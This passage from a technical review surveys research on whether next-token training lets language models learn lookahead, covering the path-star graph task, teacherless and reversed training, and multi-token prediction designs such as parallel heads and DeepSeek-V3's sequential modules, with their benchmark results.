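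Other groups have reproduced the result. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports poor next-token accuracy on graphs with three and five paths. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, used ten times as many graphs and ran each experiment 11 times, with two to five paths, and no run succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the task to test for myopia, meaning a horizon too short for the problem. The task provides no evidence about whether a model has an incentive to influence later text.

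### Hiding the answer, or turning it round

Teacherless training removes the cheat by hiding the true answer from the model's input. Write x for the prompt, r₁, …, r_T for the answer and □ for a dummy token that carries no information. Ordinary training predicts rᵢ from x and the true tokens r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, while teacherless training minimises

−Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | x, □, …, □),

with i − 1 dummy tokens after the prompt. The targets are the same, but the model has to find all of them from the prompt. In the example, it can no longer get 2 by copying from the edge that begins at 5, because nobody has told it about the 5. It has to take one step back from the goal, and to get 5 it has to take two. The later nodes have become easier versions of the problem that the first node poses.

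The order of learning fits this account. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal and then on earlier ones. Once such a model succeeds, it works out the whole path internally before writing any of it, which is substantial lookahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds a similar backward procedure in models that learn the task with extra prediction heads.

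Teacherless training is also much harder, since it leaves the model no easy tokens to start with. Across the three models and six graph shapes, it solved only five of 18 combinations, four of them with GPT-2 Large. In most of the others, the model could not even fit its training data. The method also depends on there being only one correct answer, because the model generates text with dummy tokens in place of its own earlier output. In ordinary text, where many continuations are possible, the model could easily combine the beginning of one with the end of another.

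Reversing the answer works far more reliably. If the model has to write 8, 2, 5, 7, it can find each node after the first by looking up the one edge that ends at the previous node and copying the node where that edge starts. Copying from an edge is now the correct method rather than a cheat, and no token is harder than the rest. Even the models trained from scratch scored above 96 per cent on every graph except the one with 20 paths. The reversed version uses ordinary teacher forcing, so next-token training can learn the solution when the text presents the steps in the order one would compute them.

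Bachmann and Nagarajan saw a milder form of the same pattern in three-digit addition, where carrying makes it natural to work from the last digit to the first. Their small transformer learned fastest with the digits of the sum reversed, more slowly with teacherless training, and most slowly in the usual format.

### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Frydenlund doubted that teacher forcing by itself explains the failure. One possible cause was the random order of the edges, which forces a left-to-right model to join edges that may appear in either order. Frydenlund therefore kept the edges of each path together and in sequence, and put the start and goal before the graph. An ordinary next-token model then succeeded in all 11 runs for each number of paths from two to five. But this version is much easier, because the first node always appears at a fixed distance before the goal, so a model can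 find it by position alone.

A better test used a transformer that reads the prompt in both directions but still writes its answer from left to right with teacher forcing. Frydenlund kept the edges in random order and added training examples that repeated a graph with different goals, so that the model could not connect the answer with incidental features of the graph. Up to 45 per cent of runs then succeeded on graphs with three paths. All of these runs used teacher forcing, so it cannot be sufficient to cause failure. Frydenlund also proved, with an explicit algorithm, that an ordinary left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the problem is learning one.

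A second paper extended the positive results to ordinary left-to-right models. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained a very small transformer on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. In the unmodified task it still failed, even on a graph of nine nodes. Several small changes made the task learnable on small graphs with teacher forcing and a next-token loss:

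- hiding or replacing some of the true answer tokens in the input
- naming any node on the path as the goal, instead of always the last
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

The change of goal is the most informative because it leaves the cheat fully available. In the example, the goal would sometimes be 5, and the model could copy the first node from the prompt. With 2 as the goal it would need one step back, and with 8 it would need two. Frydenlund concludes that a model can learn the task if its training includes smaller versions of the same problem, whether or not the cheat is available. The original task lacks these smaller versions because it fixes both the length of the path and the position of the goal, and teacher forcing lets the model predict the later tokens by copying.

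Bachmann and Nagarajan agree with Frydenlund that the first node is hard because the model has lost its intermediate supervision. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the objective for wasting the later tokens, while Frydenlund blames the construction of the task for offering nothing easier in their place. Both explanations fit the success of teacherless training, which makes those tokens useful again. But Frydenlund's results show that next-token training can learn this kind of lookahead.

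Frydenlund also questions whether the task measures planning. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every path before giving its answer. It could tell which nodes were first and which were last, but it usually failed to match the two ends of each path, and it learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Matching them only requires following edges, with no choice between alternatives, which suggests that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path from scattered pieces.

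None of Frydenlund's remedies worked well as the paths became longer or more numerous. Similar difficulty arises with graphs that aren't star-shaped. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers can learn to search more general graphs if the training examples are suitable. For all nodes in parallel, the transformers compute the set of nodes reachable from each one, and they enlarge these sets at every layer. But larger graphs remained harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

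### Success on the original task

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got ordinary next-token transformers to solve the path-star task without simplifying it. Their network had the same number of layers and width as Bachmann and Nagarajan's small transformer, but they generated new graphs continuously during training, up to 50 million instead of 200,000, and trained the model to predict the text of the graph as well as the path.

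The second change, scoring the edge list as well as the path, mattered a great deal. When Trainin and colleagues scored only the path, the model learned slowly or stalled. The number of fresh graphs alone would not explain the difference, since Frydenlund's unmodified runs failed with even more of them, though in a much smaller network. Predicting the edge list presumably encourages the model to keep track of how edges connect. It also makes the experiment more like pretraining, where every token of a document counts towards the loss.

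The accuracy of these models rose in two jumps. The first came when they learned to follow single edges, and the second, after a long plateau, when they learned to find the first node. The plateau would look like permanent failure to anyone who stopped training there. The amount of data required also rose steeply with the size of the graph, and training on some larger graphs used up the budget of 50 million examples. So next-token training can overcome the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan observed, but it may need a great deal of data and training to learn this kind of foresight.

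The result is different when a model has memorised the graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the original study, replaced the new graph in every prompt with one very large fixed graph. During training, the model learned the graph's edges one at a time, in both directions, and practised complete paths to about three-quarters of the end nodes. It then had to write the path to an end node whose full path it had never seen. Transformers and Mamba models did this with up to 100 per cent accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes.

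They could do so even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them only on the single edges and the first node, which models cannot learn in isolation when the graph is in the prompt. This seems to be because of how the network stores the edges. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and training moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path close together. The model can then find the first node by picking the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most like the goal's, instead of looking up each edge along the path in turn. The researchers could not fully explain why this arrangement emerges, since the model could also have stored every edge as a separate fact.

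The same paper reproduced the original failure with graphs in the prompt, so the two findings do not conflict. The difficulty applies to connections that the model first sees in its context. Facts seen repeatedly in training may already be organised so that distant connections are easy to find.

### Changing the data instead of the objective

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep the next-token loss but rearrange the training text. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and encloses it in special markers. In the example, the answer 7, 5, 2, 8 might become 7, then 2 between markers, then 5, 2, 8. The model must predict the 2 before seeing the 5, so it cannot use the cheat and has to work backwards from the goal. Trelawney leaves half of the training examples unaltered to preserve ordinary language modelling.

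Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 on 200,000 examples. With standard training, it scored 50, 20 and 5 per cent on graphs with two, five and 20 paths of five nodes each, exactly what guessing would give. With the rearranged data, it scored 100 per cent on all three, even when it wrote the answer directly without inserting a marked piece. By practising on later nodes, the model had apparently learned a computation that it could also use to predict the first.

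On a graph with two paths of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the model answered directly. The best variant reached 91 per cent when the model first wrote a marked passage of its own. For longer paths, the model seems to need a written intermediate step, much as other models need a chain of thought. The method also depended on the architecture, since a Mamba model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 5 per cent on the graph with 20 paths.

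### What the task says about ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure would affect storytelling. They imagine a story in which Bob turns against his friend Alex, then reveals with his dying words that he was a double agent who had failed on purpose. An author needs to know the secret before writing the betrayal. But by the time a model in training has to predict the explanation, the betrayal and the confession are already in its context, so it can learn to write explanations that follow from whatever has already happened. It might never learn to prepare for them, and would then generate twists at random and justify them afterwards. They present this as a conjecture that would be hard to test, and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation at all.

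The experiments suggest that next-token training completely fails to learn to look ahead only under an unusual combination of three conditions. An early token must depend on later ones through a long computation, where learning only part of it doesn't reduce the loss; the later tokens must be easy to predict once the early one is known; and the training data must contain no easier cases to learn from. Ordinary text rarely meets the last condition, because stories vary in length and complexity, and some foreshadow an event only a sentence ahead.

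Even base models learn to plan for the rhyme in a couplet, although a similar shortcut is available: a model could write the second line without a plan and look back for a rhyme when it reaches the end. They may learn to plan because looking even a little ahead helps predict the next few words, and because there are plenty of easy examples.

Mathematical writing comes closer to the path-star task. A proof in analysis may begin by setting δ = ε/7, a choice that makes sense only after a later calculation has produced seven terms. Given the 7, each later line follows by routine algebra, so a model could learn the algebra well and still guess at the constant. The mathematician did the calculation first and then wrote the proof in the opposite order. Textbooks also contain short proofs, which should help, but a constant that depends on many steps would still take a lot of training to learn. A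 chain of thought can avoid this problem because the model can do the calculation before it starts the proof, just as it can trace a path back from the goal before giving its answer.

Parity, on which Xu and colleagues found no sign of the answer until the count was complete, is a related task. Frydenlund cites a construction that turns parity problems into path-star problems, so finding the first node is at least as hard as computing parity. In both tasks, changing one element of the input can change the whole answer, and such functions are notoriously hard for transformers to learn.

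Direct evidence from stories is thin and mixed. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on 300,000 short children's stories in which they had copied later sentences to earlier points as goals, then had GPT-4 compare its stories with those of an ordinarily trained model. When the new model received an explicit goal, GPT-4 preferred its stories 77 per cent of the time to those the ordinary model wrote from example prompts. Without a goal, GPT-4 preferred them only 40 per cent of the time. The rearranged data had made the model better at reaching a supplied ending, but not at telling a story unaided.

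For natural text, the path-star task is better evidence that next-token training needs many examples to learn to look ahead than that it can't learn to. Trainin and colleagues' models did learn to look ahead, but only after far more examples than they needed to learn to copy. A pretraining corpus may contain millions of examples of common patterns such as rhyme, but very few of any particular long dependency. If another objective could teach models to look ahead from fewer examples, it would help most with these rare dependencies.

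## How does multi-token prediction work, and what does it improve in large models?

Multi-token prediction keeps the ordinary next-token loss and adds losses on tokens further ahead. Many of the large models released in 2025 and 2026 use one of two versions of it. The versions differ in what information the model has when it makes the extra predictions, which affects how much foresight the training requires.

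### Parallel heads on one trunk

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached several heads to a single trunk. From the trunk's state at position t, head 1 predicts the next token, head 2 the token after that, and so on up to head n. Each head is one transformer layer, and all of them share the last step, which converts a state into probabilities over the vocabulary. Training minimises

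Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where pᵢ is the prediction of head i and i runs from 1 to n. With n = 1 this is the ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose a training text contains "She moved to San Francisco in June", with one token per word. In ordinary training, the model uses its state at "to" to predict only "San". With four heads, it must also predict "Francisco", "in" and "June" from that state. In ordinary training, the loss on "Francisco" affects the state at "to" only indirectly, through the next position, where the model has already seen "San".

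Each head predicts its token without access to the other heads' predictions. Suppose a given context is followed by "San Francisco" half of the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The best first head gives "San" and "Los" 0.5 each, and the best second head gives "Francisco" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. Both marginal distributions are correct, but sampling from the heads separately would produce "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half of the time. The true joint distribution gives those combinations a probability of zero, and separate heads cannot express that distribution. Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMTP*, state the underlying assumption that future tokens are independent of one another given the trunk's state.

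The extra heads are therefore not reliable enough to generate text on their own. The simplest option is to discard them after training and generate with head 1 as usual. The alternative is speculative decoding, in which the extra heads draft the next few tokens and head 1 checks them all in one pass, much as the frozen model did in Apple's mask-token experiments. This produces the same output as ordinary generation, but faster. In a 7-billion-parameter model with four heads, Gloeckle and colleagues found that 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens passed this check on code, which made generation three times as fast. On ordinary prose, generation was 2.7 times as fast.

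### DeepSeek-V3's sequential modules

The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the design for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for any one token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a chain of modules, each of which receives the true token that the previous step had to predict. Let h⁰ᵢ be the main model's state at position i. Leaving out some rescaling, module k computes

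hᵏᵢ = Blockₖ(Mₖ[hᵏ⁻¹ᵢ ; e(tᵢ₊ₖ)]).

Here e(tᵢ₊ₖ) is the embedding of the true token k places ahead, and the square brackets concatenate the two vectors. The matrix Mₖ shrinks the result to the usual length, and Blockₖ is a transformer layer. The main model's output head then uses hᵏᵢ to predict the token at position i + k + 1.

At "to", the main model predicts "San". The first module combines the state at "to" with the embedding of "San" and predicts "Francisco". The embedding comes from the training text, even if the main model predicted a different token. Because the module is given "San", it does not need to split its probability between "Francisco" and "Angeles". A chain of such predictions can represent the joint distribution because each one is conditional on the tokens before it.

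The total loss is the next-token loss plus λ times the average of the module losses. DeepSeek-V3 used a single module, so it was trained to predict only one token beyond the next. DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. The module's loss therefore counted for much less than the next-token loss, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues gave every head the same weight.

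DeepSeek gave two reasons for the extra loss. It supplies more training signal per token, and it may lead the model to prepare its internal states for later predictions. The second effect is probably weaker here than with parallel heads, because the module receives "San" before predicting "Francisco", which makes "Francisco" easy to predict. The state at "to" only has to contain whatever else might help predict the token after "San".

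### Which tokens the extra losses emphasise

Gloeckle and colleagues offer an explanation, which they label speculation, of why parallel heads might improve a model even if nobody uses the extra heads afterwards. Call the next token X and the one after it Y. The entropy H(X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach on X from the context. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing one of the tokens would lower the loss on the other. Then

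H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

The first line describes next-token training and the second describes two-token training. The last term, H(Y|X), is the loss that next-token training would incur at the following position anyway. Apart from that term, the two-token loss differs by counting the mutual information twice, which puts more weight on tokens that determine what comes later.

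Compare the two cities with a harmless choice between synonyms:

| Equally likely continuations | H(X) | I(X;Y) | Next-token loss at this position | Two-token loss at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big dog" or "large dog" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

If the context leaves the choice open, training cannot reduce these numbers, and the extra weight has no benefit. That weight matters when the context contains a clue that the model has not yet learned to use, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge three pages earlier. Learning to use that clue reduces the next-token loss by up to 0.69 and the two-token loss by up to 1.39. Learning to use a clue about which synonyms the author prefers reduces either loss by at most 0.69.

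The second 0.69 arises because head 2 has no information about which city head 1 is predicting. A DeepSeek module has that information, so its loss on "Francisco" is H(Y|X), which is zero here, and the total falls back to 0.69. The argument therefore supports the parallel design but does not apply to the sequential one.

Gloeckle and colleagues also count loss terms to argue that multi-token prediction gives more weight to choice points, which are tokens that nobody can predict in advance and that determine the tokens after them. With four heads, the position just before a choice point has four difficult targets: the choice itself and three of its consequences. Going backwards, the three earlier positions have three, two and one. That makes ten terms, or n(n + 1)/2 for n heads, compared with four for a token without consequences. Relative to other tokens, the choice gets 2.5 times as much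 weight as in next-token training.

Grammar is another reason for a model to anticipate later words. In Hölderlin's line "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" ("How could words be enough for my thirsty soul?"), the verb "genügen" comes last but determines the case of the three words before it, so a model has to anticipate the verb to get the ending of "meiner" right. Next-token training rewards this, as it does with "an accountant", but a fourth head directly trains the state before "meiner" to predict the verb.

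### The results of 2024

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code and tested them on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems. These are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt:

| Parameters | MBPP, next-token | MBPP, four heads | HumanEval, next-token | HumanEval, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
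| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The largest multi-token model solved 17 per cent more problems on MBPP (4.5 percentage points) and 12 per cent more on HumanEval (1.7 points) than its next-token counterpart. The smallest multi-token models did worse than their next-token counterparts. This may be partly because Gloeckle and colleagues removed a layer from the trunk for each extra head, to keep the total number of parameters the same. Removing three layers takes away a sixth of the smallest model's depth but less than a tenth of the largest model's.

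At 7 billion parameters, models with four heads did best on both tests, while those with eight scored below the next-token baseline on HumanEval. The largest gain came in models that read text byte by byte, where predicting eight bytes at a time raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 per cent. A byte is usually a single letter, so a byte-level model must predict several bytes to look even one word ahead.

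Outside code, the results were mixed. On six standard language benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, a 7-billion-parameter model with two heads matched the baseline and one with four heads did worse. Both wrote slightly better summaries than the baseline.

DeepSeek tested its own design on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller had 15.7 billion parameters in total and the larger 228.7 billion. DeepSeek trained each model with and without the multi-token prediction module, then discarded the module before testing, so both versions were the same size in use.

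| Test | Small, next-token | Small, with module | Large, next-token | Large, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Loss on the Pile, in bits per byte | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The 9.2-point gain on HumanEval is less impressive than it looks. The test has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to about 15 of them, and the score on MBPP, a similar test, barely moved. DeepSeek also reports that the HumanEval score rose from 40.2 to 46.3 when it changed how a model of the same size distributes work among its experts, a change unrelated to predicting further ahead.

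### Learning the same things sooner

Several of these results suggest that multi-token prediction makes better use of limited data. Gloeckle and colleagues' two-head model was clearly ahead of the baseline on GSM8K after 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, but it was behind after 500 billion. Its average advantage on summaries shrank from 0.51 to 0.28 points over the same interval. On code, four passes through the data reduced the four-head model's lead on MBPP from 3.8 points to 2.4 and erased its lead on HumanEval.

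A small experiment shows how this could happen. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested them on induction, which here meant correctly completing a two-token name that had appeared before when its first token came up again. Up to 30 million parameters, models with two heads learned this much better than next-token models, some of which hardly learned it at all. From 100 million parameters, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers used better training text, which made the skill necessary early on, only the smallest models still benefited. They conclude that the extra loss helps a model learn to carry information from one position to another. Once the model can do that, completing a name is an ordinary next-token task, and the extra loss slightly hinders it.

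The extra loss also improved small models on an artificial polynomial arithmetic task more than tripling their size did. The experiment used only models with 30 and 100 million parameters, so it didn't test whether a larger next-token model would catch up.

A more recent test had similar results to DeepSeek's. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 105 billion tokens with and without one extra prediction. The extra prediction significantly improved benchmark scores and added 7 per cent to training time, but the validation loss was nearly identical with and without it. If the model had become much better at using foresight to choose its next token, such as when choosing between "a" and "an", we might expect a lower next-token loss. However, the loss is an average over all tokens, so it could hide an improvement at a few important ones.

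### Attempts to improve the objective

Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tried to make the method work in models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters by changing the number of heads during training. Their forward curriculum starts with one head and adds more, while the reverse curriculum starts with all the heads and ends with ordinary next-token training. With four heads throughout, the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 1.08 to 1.19 bits per byte, even though these heads took no layers from the trunk. A shallower trunk therefore cannot fully explain why the method works poorly in small models.

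The reverse curriculum lowered this loss by 6 per cent, which still left it above the next-token baseline. The curriculum did better than the baseline only in byte-level models. It also lost most or all of the speed gain, because the extra heads had stopped training long before the end. The forward curriculum kept the speed gain but helped the main head less.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* argues that exact prediction gets harder the further ahead a token is. In a small model with 16 heads, each head had a higher loss than the one before it and improved more slowly. The paper instead proposes token-order prediction, which trains the model to predict only which tokens are coming and roughly in what order. With a window of four, the words in the continuation "San Francisco in June" get scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A softmax converts these scores into target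 shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A single extra output layer learns to match these shares, while the ordinary head still generates the text.

At 7 billion parameters, this objective beat next-token training on seven of nine standard benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, models trained with it scored 30.9 per cent, against 24.3 for next-token training and 23.4 for parallel heads. Models trained with it also solved path-star graphs on which both kinds of multi-token prediction failed. The comparison with DeepSeek's design is less reliable, because the researchers used three extra predictions at full weight, whereas DeepSeek used one at reduced weight. After further training on mathematics, their version of DeepSeek's design scored 7.5 per cent on GSM8K, which they attribute to overfitting.

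The ranking reversed when the same models drafted text. On Wikipedia articles, the 7-billion-parameter model with sequential modules advanced 3.03 tokens per pass, the one with parallel heads 2.39, and the one with token-order prediction 1.52. So an objective can improve a model's answers without making it good at drafting, and vice versa.

Cui and colleagues found that the extra losses can harm a model that has already finished pretraining. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each model's average score was 0.4 to 1.3 points lower with parallel heads than with the next-token loss alone. When they removed the losses on predictions that reached past a sudden rise in uncertainty, such as the start of a new idea, all three models did slightly better than with next-token fine-tuning.

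This fits poorly with Gloeckle and colleagues' explanation. Uncertainty should rise suddenly at a choice point, and in their account, predictions that reach past that point help by giving it extra weight. Cui and colleagues removed most of that weight and got better results. The explanation may still hold for pretraining from scratch, because Cui and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly, on 10,000 examples, and Gloeckle and colleagues also saw no significant benefit when they added heads to a finished model.

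Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, a paper from November 2026, ask what is lost when a model treats an answer as a series of blocks. They add up the uncertainty about each block given only the question, and subtract the uncertainty about the answer as a whole. When the model generates without seeing the correct answer, the difference is

Δ = Σₘ I(Tₘ; T₁, …, Tₘ₋₁ | X),

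where X is the question and Tₘ is block m of the correct answer. This is the amount of information that earlier blocks carry about later ones. If the answer is "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability and each word is a block, Δ is 0.69. It depends on the data and on where the blocks begin and end, but not on the model's weights, so better training cannot reduce it.

Splitting a block into smaller ones can only increase Δ, so by this measure a next-token model, which uses blocks of one token, has a gap at least as large as a multi-token model's. In practice, Jiang and colleagues worry that errors in one block mislead the next, so they train the heads on the full context and also on a copy with random parts hidden. In fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average score over six tasks in four cases out of five, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. On the harder of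 the two mathematics tests, it beat ordinary multi-token training in only one case.

### What the models of 2026 use it for

DeepSeek's sequential design has become the most common one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) lists Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax, Xiaomi and NVIDIA models among those that use it, along with DeepSeek's later models. It lists none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Developers' own reports mention both better training and faster generation. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax pretrained M2 with one module and the same loss weights as DeepSeek (0.3, later 0.1) to obtain a richer training signal. Late in training, it went from one module to three so that the model could draft more tokens at a time. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also credits the method with improving both model quality and speed. Mellum2 keeps its module only for drafting.

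Much of the further development now aims at faster generation. The Hy3 model, for example, had a single module trained to predict one step from the true text, but drafting several tokens means running it repeatedly on its own guesses. *AngelSpec* (2026) describes retraining the module on such chains of guesses to reduce the mismatch between training and use. Faster drafting also reduces the computing time needed for reinforcement learning, much of which goes to generating rollouts, the texts that the model writes for the training process to score.

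### Drafting well and seeing further

DeepSeek-V3's module proposes a second token that the main model accepts 85 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. This high acceptance rate is weak evidence of foresight, because the module receives the first token as input when it predicts the second, and many second tokens are routine. In NVIDIA's tests, acceptance fell with each additional draft token in every model compared.

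A higher draft acceptance rate does not reliably come with more accurate answers either. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary multi-token training on GSM8K, using two models and one to five draft heads. Their method had the higher acceptance rate in nine of the ten comparisons but the higher accuracy in only three.

Gloeckle and colleagues found more direct evidence of a longer horizon. Extra heads trained with the trunk from the start predicted later tokens much more accurately than heads fine-tuned onto a finished next-token model, which suggests that multi-token training puts more information about the next few tokens into the trunk's state. The improvement in the model's answers also seems to come from the trunk, because the best results on a set of difficult programming problems came from pretraining with four heads, removing three of them, and fine-tuning with the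 next-token loss alone.

Like the probes of next-token models, these results don't show that the model uses the information to choose the current token. A higher HumanEval score could come from such planning or from a trunk that learned ordinary skills sooner. Telling these apart requires tasks in which the correct next token depends on a known later computation, and an analysis of what the trunk learns from the extra gradient.

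## Does multi-token training teach planning or copy foresight the model already has?

Two papers from 2026 give answers that appear opposite but can both be right, because a prediction that is easy at a later position may be hard to make at an earlier one. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues report that extra prediction heads let small transformers solve puzzles they fail to solve with next-token training. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh shows that part of the training signal from extra heads only trains them to match predictions the model will make anyway a few tokens later, and that models do better when the trunk receives only this part.

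### Puzzles that need a plan before the first token

Huang and colleagues trained parallel heads on a shared trunk, then generated answers one token at a time with only the first head, so any improvement had to come from the trunk. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, a model with a single extra head reached 100 per cent accuracy after training on 500,000 examples. A model trained only on next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent however much data it had.

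The path 7, 5, 2, 8 from the earlier example suggests why one extra token can be enough. The extra head has to predict 2 at the 7 and 8 at the 5. Both targets are nearer the goal than the 5, which is the difficult target for the ordinary head. The extra head thus supplies the easier versions of the problem that, on Frydenlund's account, the original task lacks. However, both kinds of multi-token prediction failed on the star graphs in the token-order prediction experiments.

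Huang and colleagues also used binary trees to test whether the extra head helps only by avoiding the Clever Hans cheat. Every node along the path forks, so knowing the previous node is no longer enough to predict the next one. Next-token models did learn this task, and improved with more data and more parameters. Multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. The comparison is less informative at the largest data and model sizes, because the number of possible trees is finite and a large model might memorise them all.

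Two further puzzles gave very different results. In 3-SAT, the model must set seven variables to true or false so that all 45 clauses hold, and a wrong first value can rule out every solution. In Countdown, it must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, 11, 14, 40 and 97 make 19 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tokens predicted from each position | 3-SAT | Countdown |
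|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token training) | 10.40 | 60.27 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 60.36 |
| 3 | 69.50 | 63.20 |
| 4 | 63.10 | 62.09 |
| 5 | 82.83 | 62.75 |
| 6 | 82.00 | 63.17 |
| 7 | 87.47 | 64.93 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because Huang and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training for Countdown, but the accuracy after 300 passes through only 50,000 formulas for 3-SAT. By then a model may have begun to memorise its training data, so some of the large gain on 3-SAT could come from resistance to overfitting. A Countdown solution is also longer than the seven truth values in a 3-SAT solution, so seven heads may not predict much beyond its first step.

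### How an extra head can train the first layer

Huang and colleagues worked out a mechanism for the smallest star graph, which has two paths of three nodes. Take the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, with 0 as the goal and 3 as the start. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the start:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

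The correct path is 3, 6, 0, and the hard part is to predict the 6 from position 10. A transformer with two layers can do it as follows:

1. In the first layer, every position copies the token just before it. Position 10 now has the goal, 0, and position 4, which holds the 0 of the edge 6→0, now has the 6.
2. In the second layer, position 10 looks for a position in the edge list that holds a 0. It finds position 4 and copies the 6 collected there. A learned penalty keeps it from choosing position 9, which also holds a 0.

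Next-token training has trouble finding this solution because the first step is useless until the second is in place. At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the prediction is an average of everything the first layer has collected. The correct answer can be anywhere in the edge list, but never at position 9, which always holds the goal. The gradient therefore reduces attention to the preceding position and increases attention to positions further back, which is the opposite of what the solution requires.

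The extra head has to predict the token after next, which is the goal, from the first layer's output, bypassing the second layer. Since the goal is always at position 9, the head's loss falls when position 10 attends to the position before it. The first layer's attention depends only on distance, so position 4 also learns to attend to the position before it and picks up the 6. The second layer then only has to learn to match one 0 with another. Huang and colleagues prove that both stages converge to this solution.

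The proof relies on strong simplifications. The model keeps a token's identity separate from its position, and its output heads are fixed, as are many of its other weights, which are set to zero. The first layer trains on the extra loss alone and is then frozen while the second trains on the loss for the hard token, whereas real training updates all layers on both losses at once. The result for next-token training concerns only the gradient at the starting point, so it shows that training starts in the wrong direction but not that it can never recover.

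The solution is also incomplete, because once the model has written the 6, the same two steps produce another 6 instead of the 0. The loss on that token is large, but its gradient is almost zero, so further training would barely correct the error. A working model needs another mechanism for the easy token.

To see whether larger models do something similar, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with eight layers and 25 million parameters on graphs with five paths. The next-token model got 97 per cent of its training examples right but only 20 per cent of new ones, which is chance. A model trained to predict three tokens at a time got 100 per cent of both. When choosing the first node, the three-token model attended strongly to the goal in its third and fourth layers, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start node in its last two. These attention patterns fit the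 proposed mechanism, but they are weaker evidence than intervening on the model's states would provide. More generally, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found reason to expect shortcuts even where behaviour improves.

### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star problem has one right answer, but much writing that needs a plan has many. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

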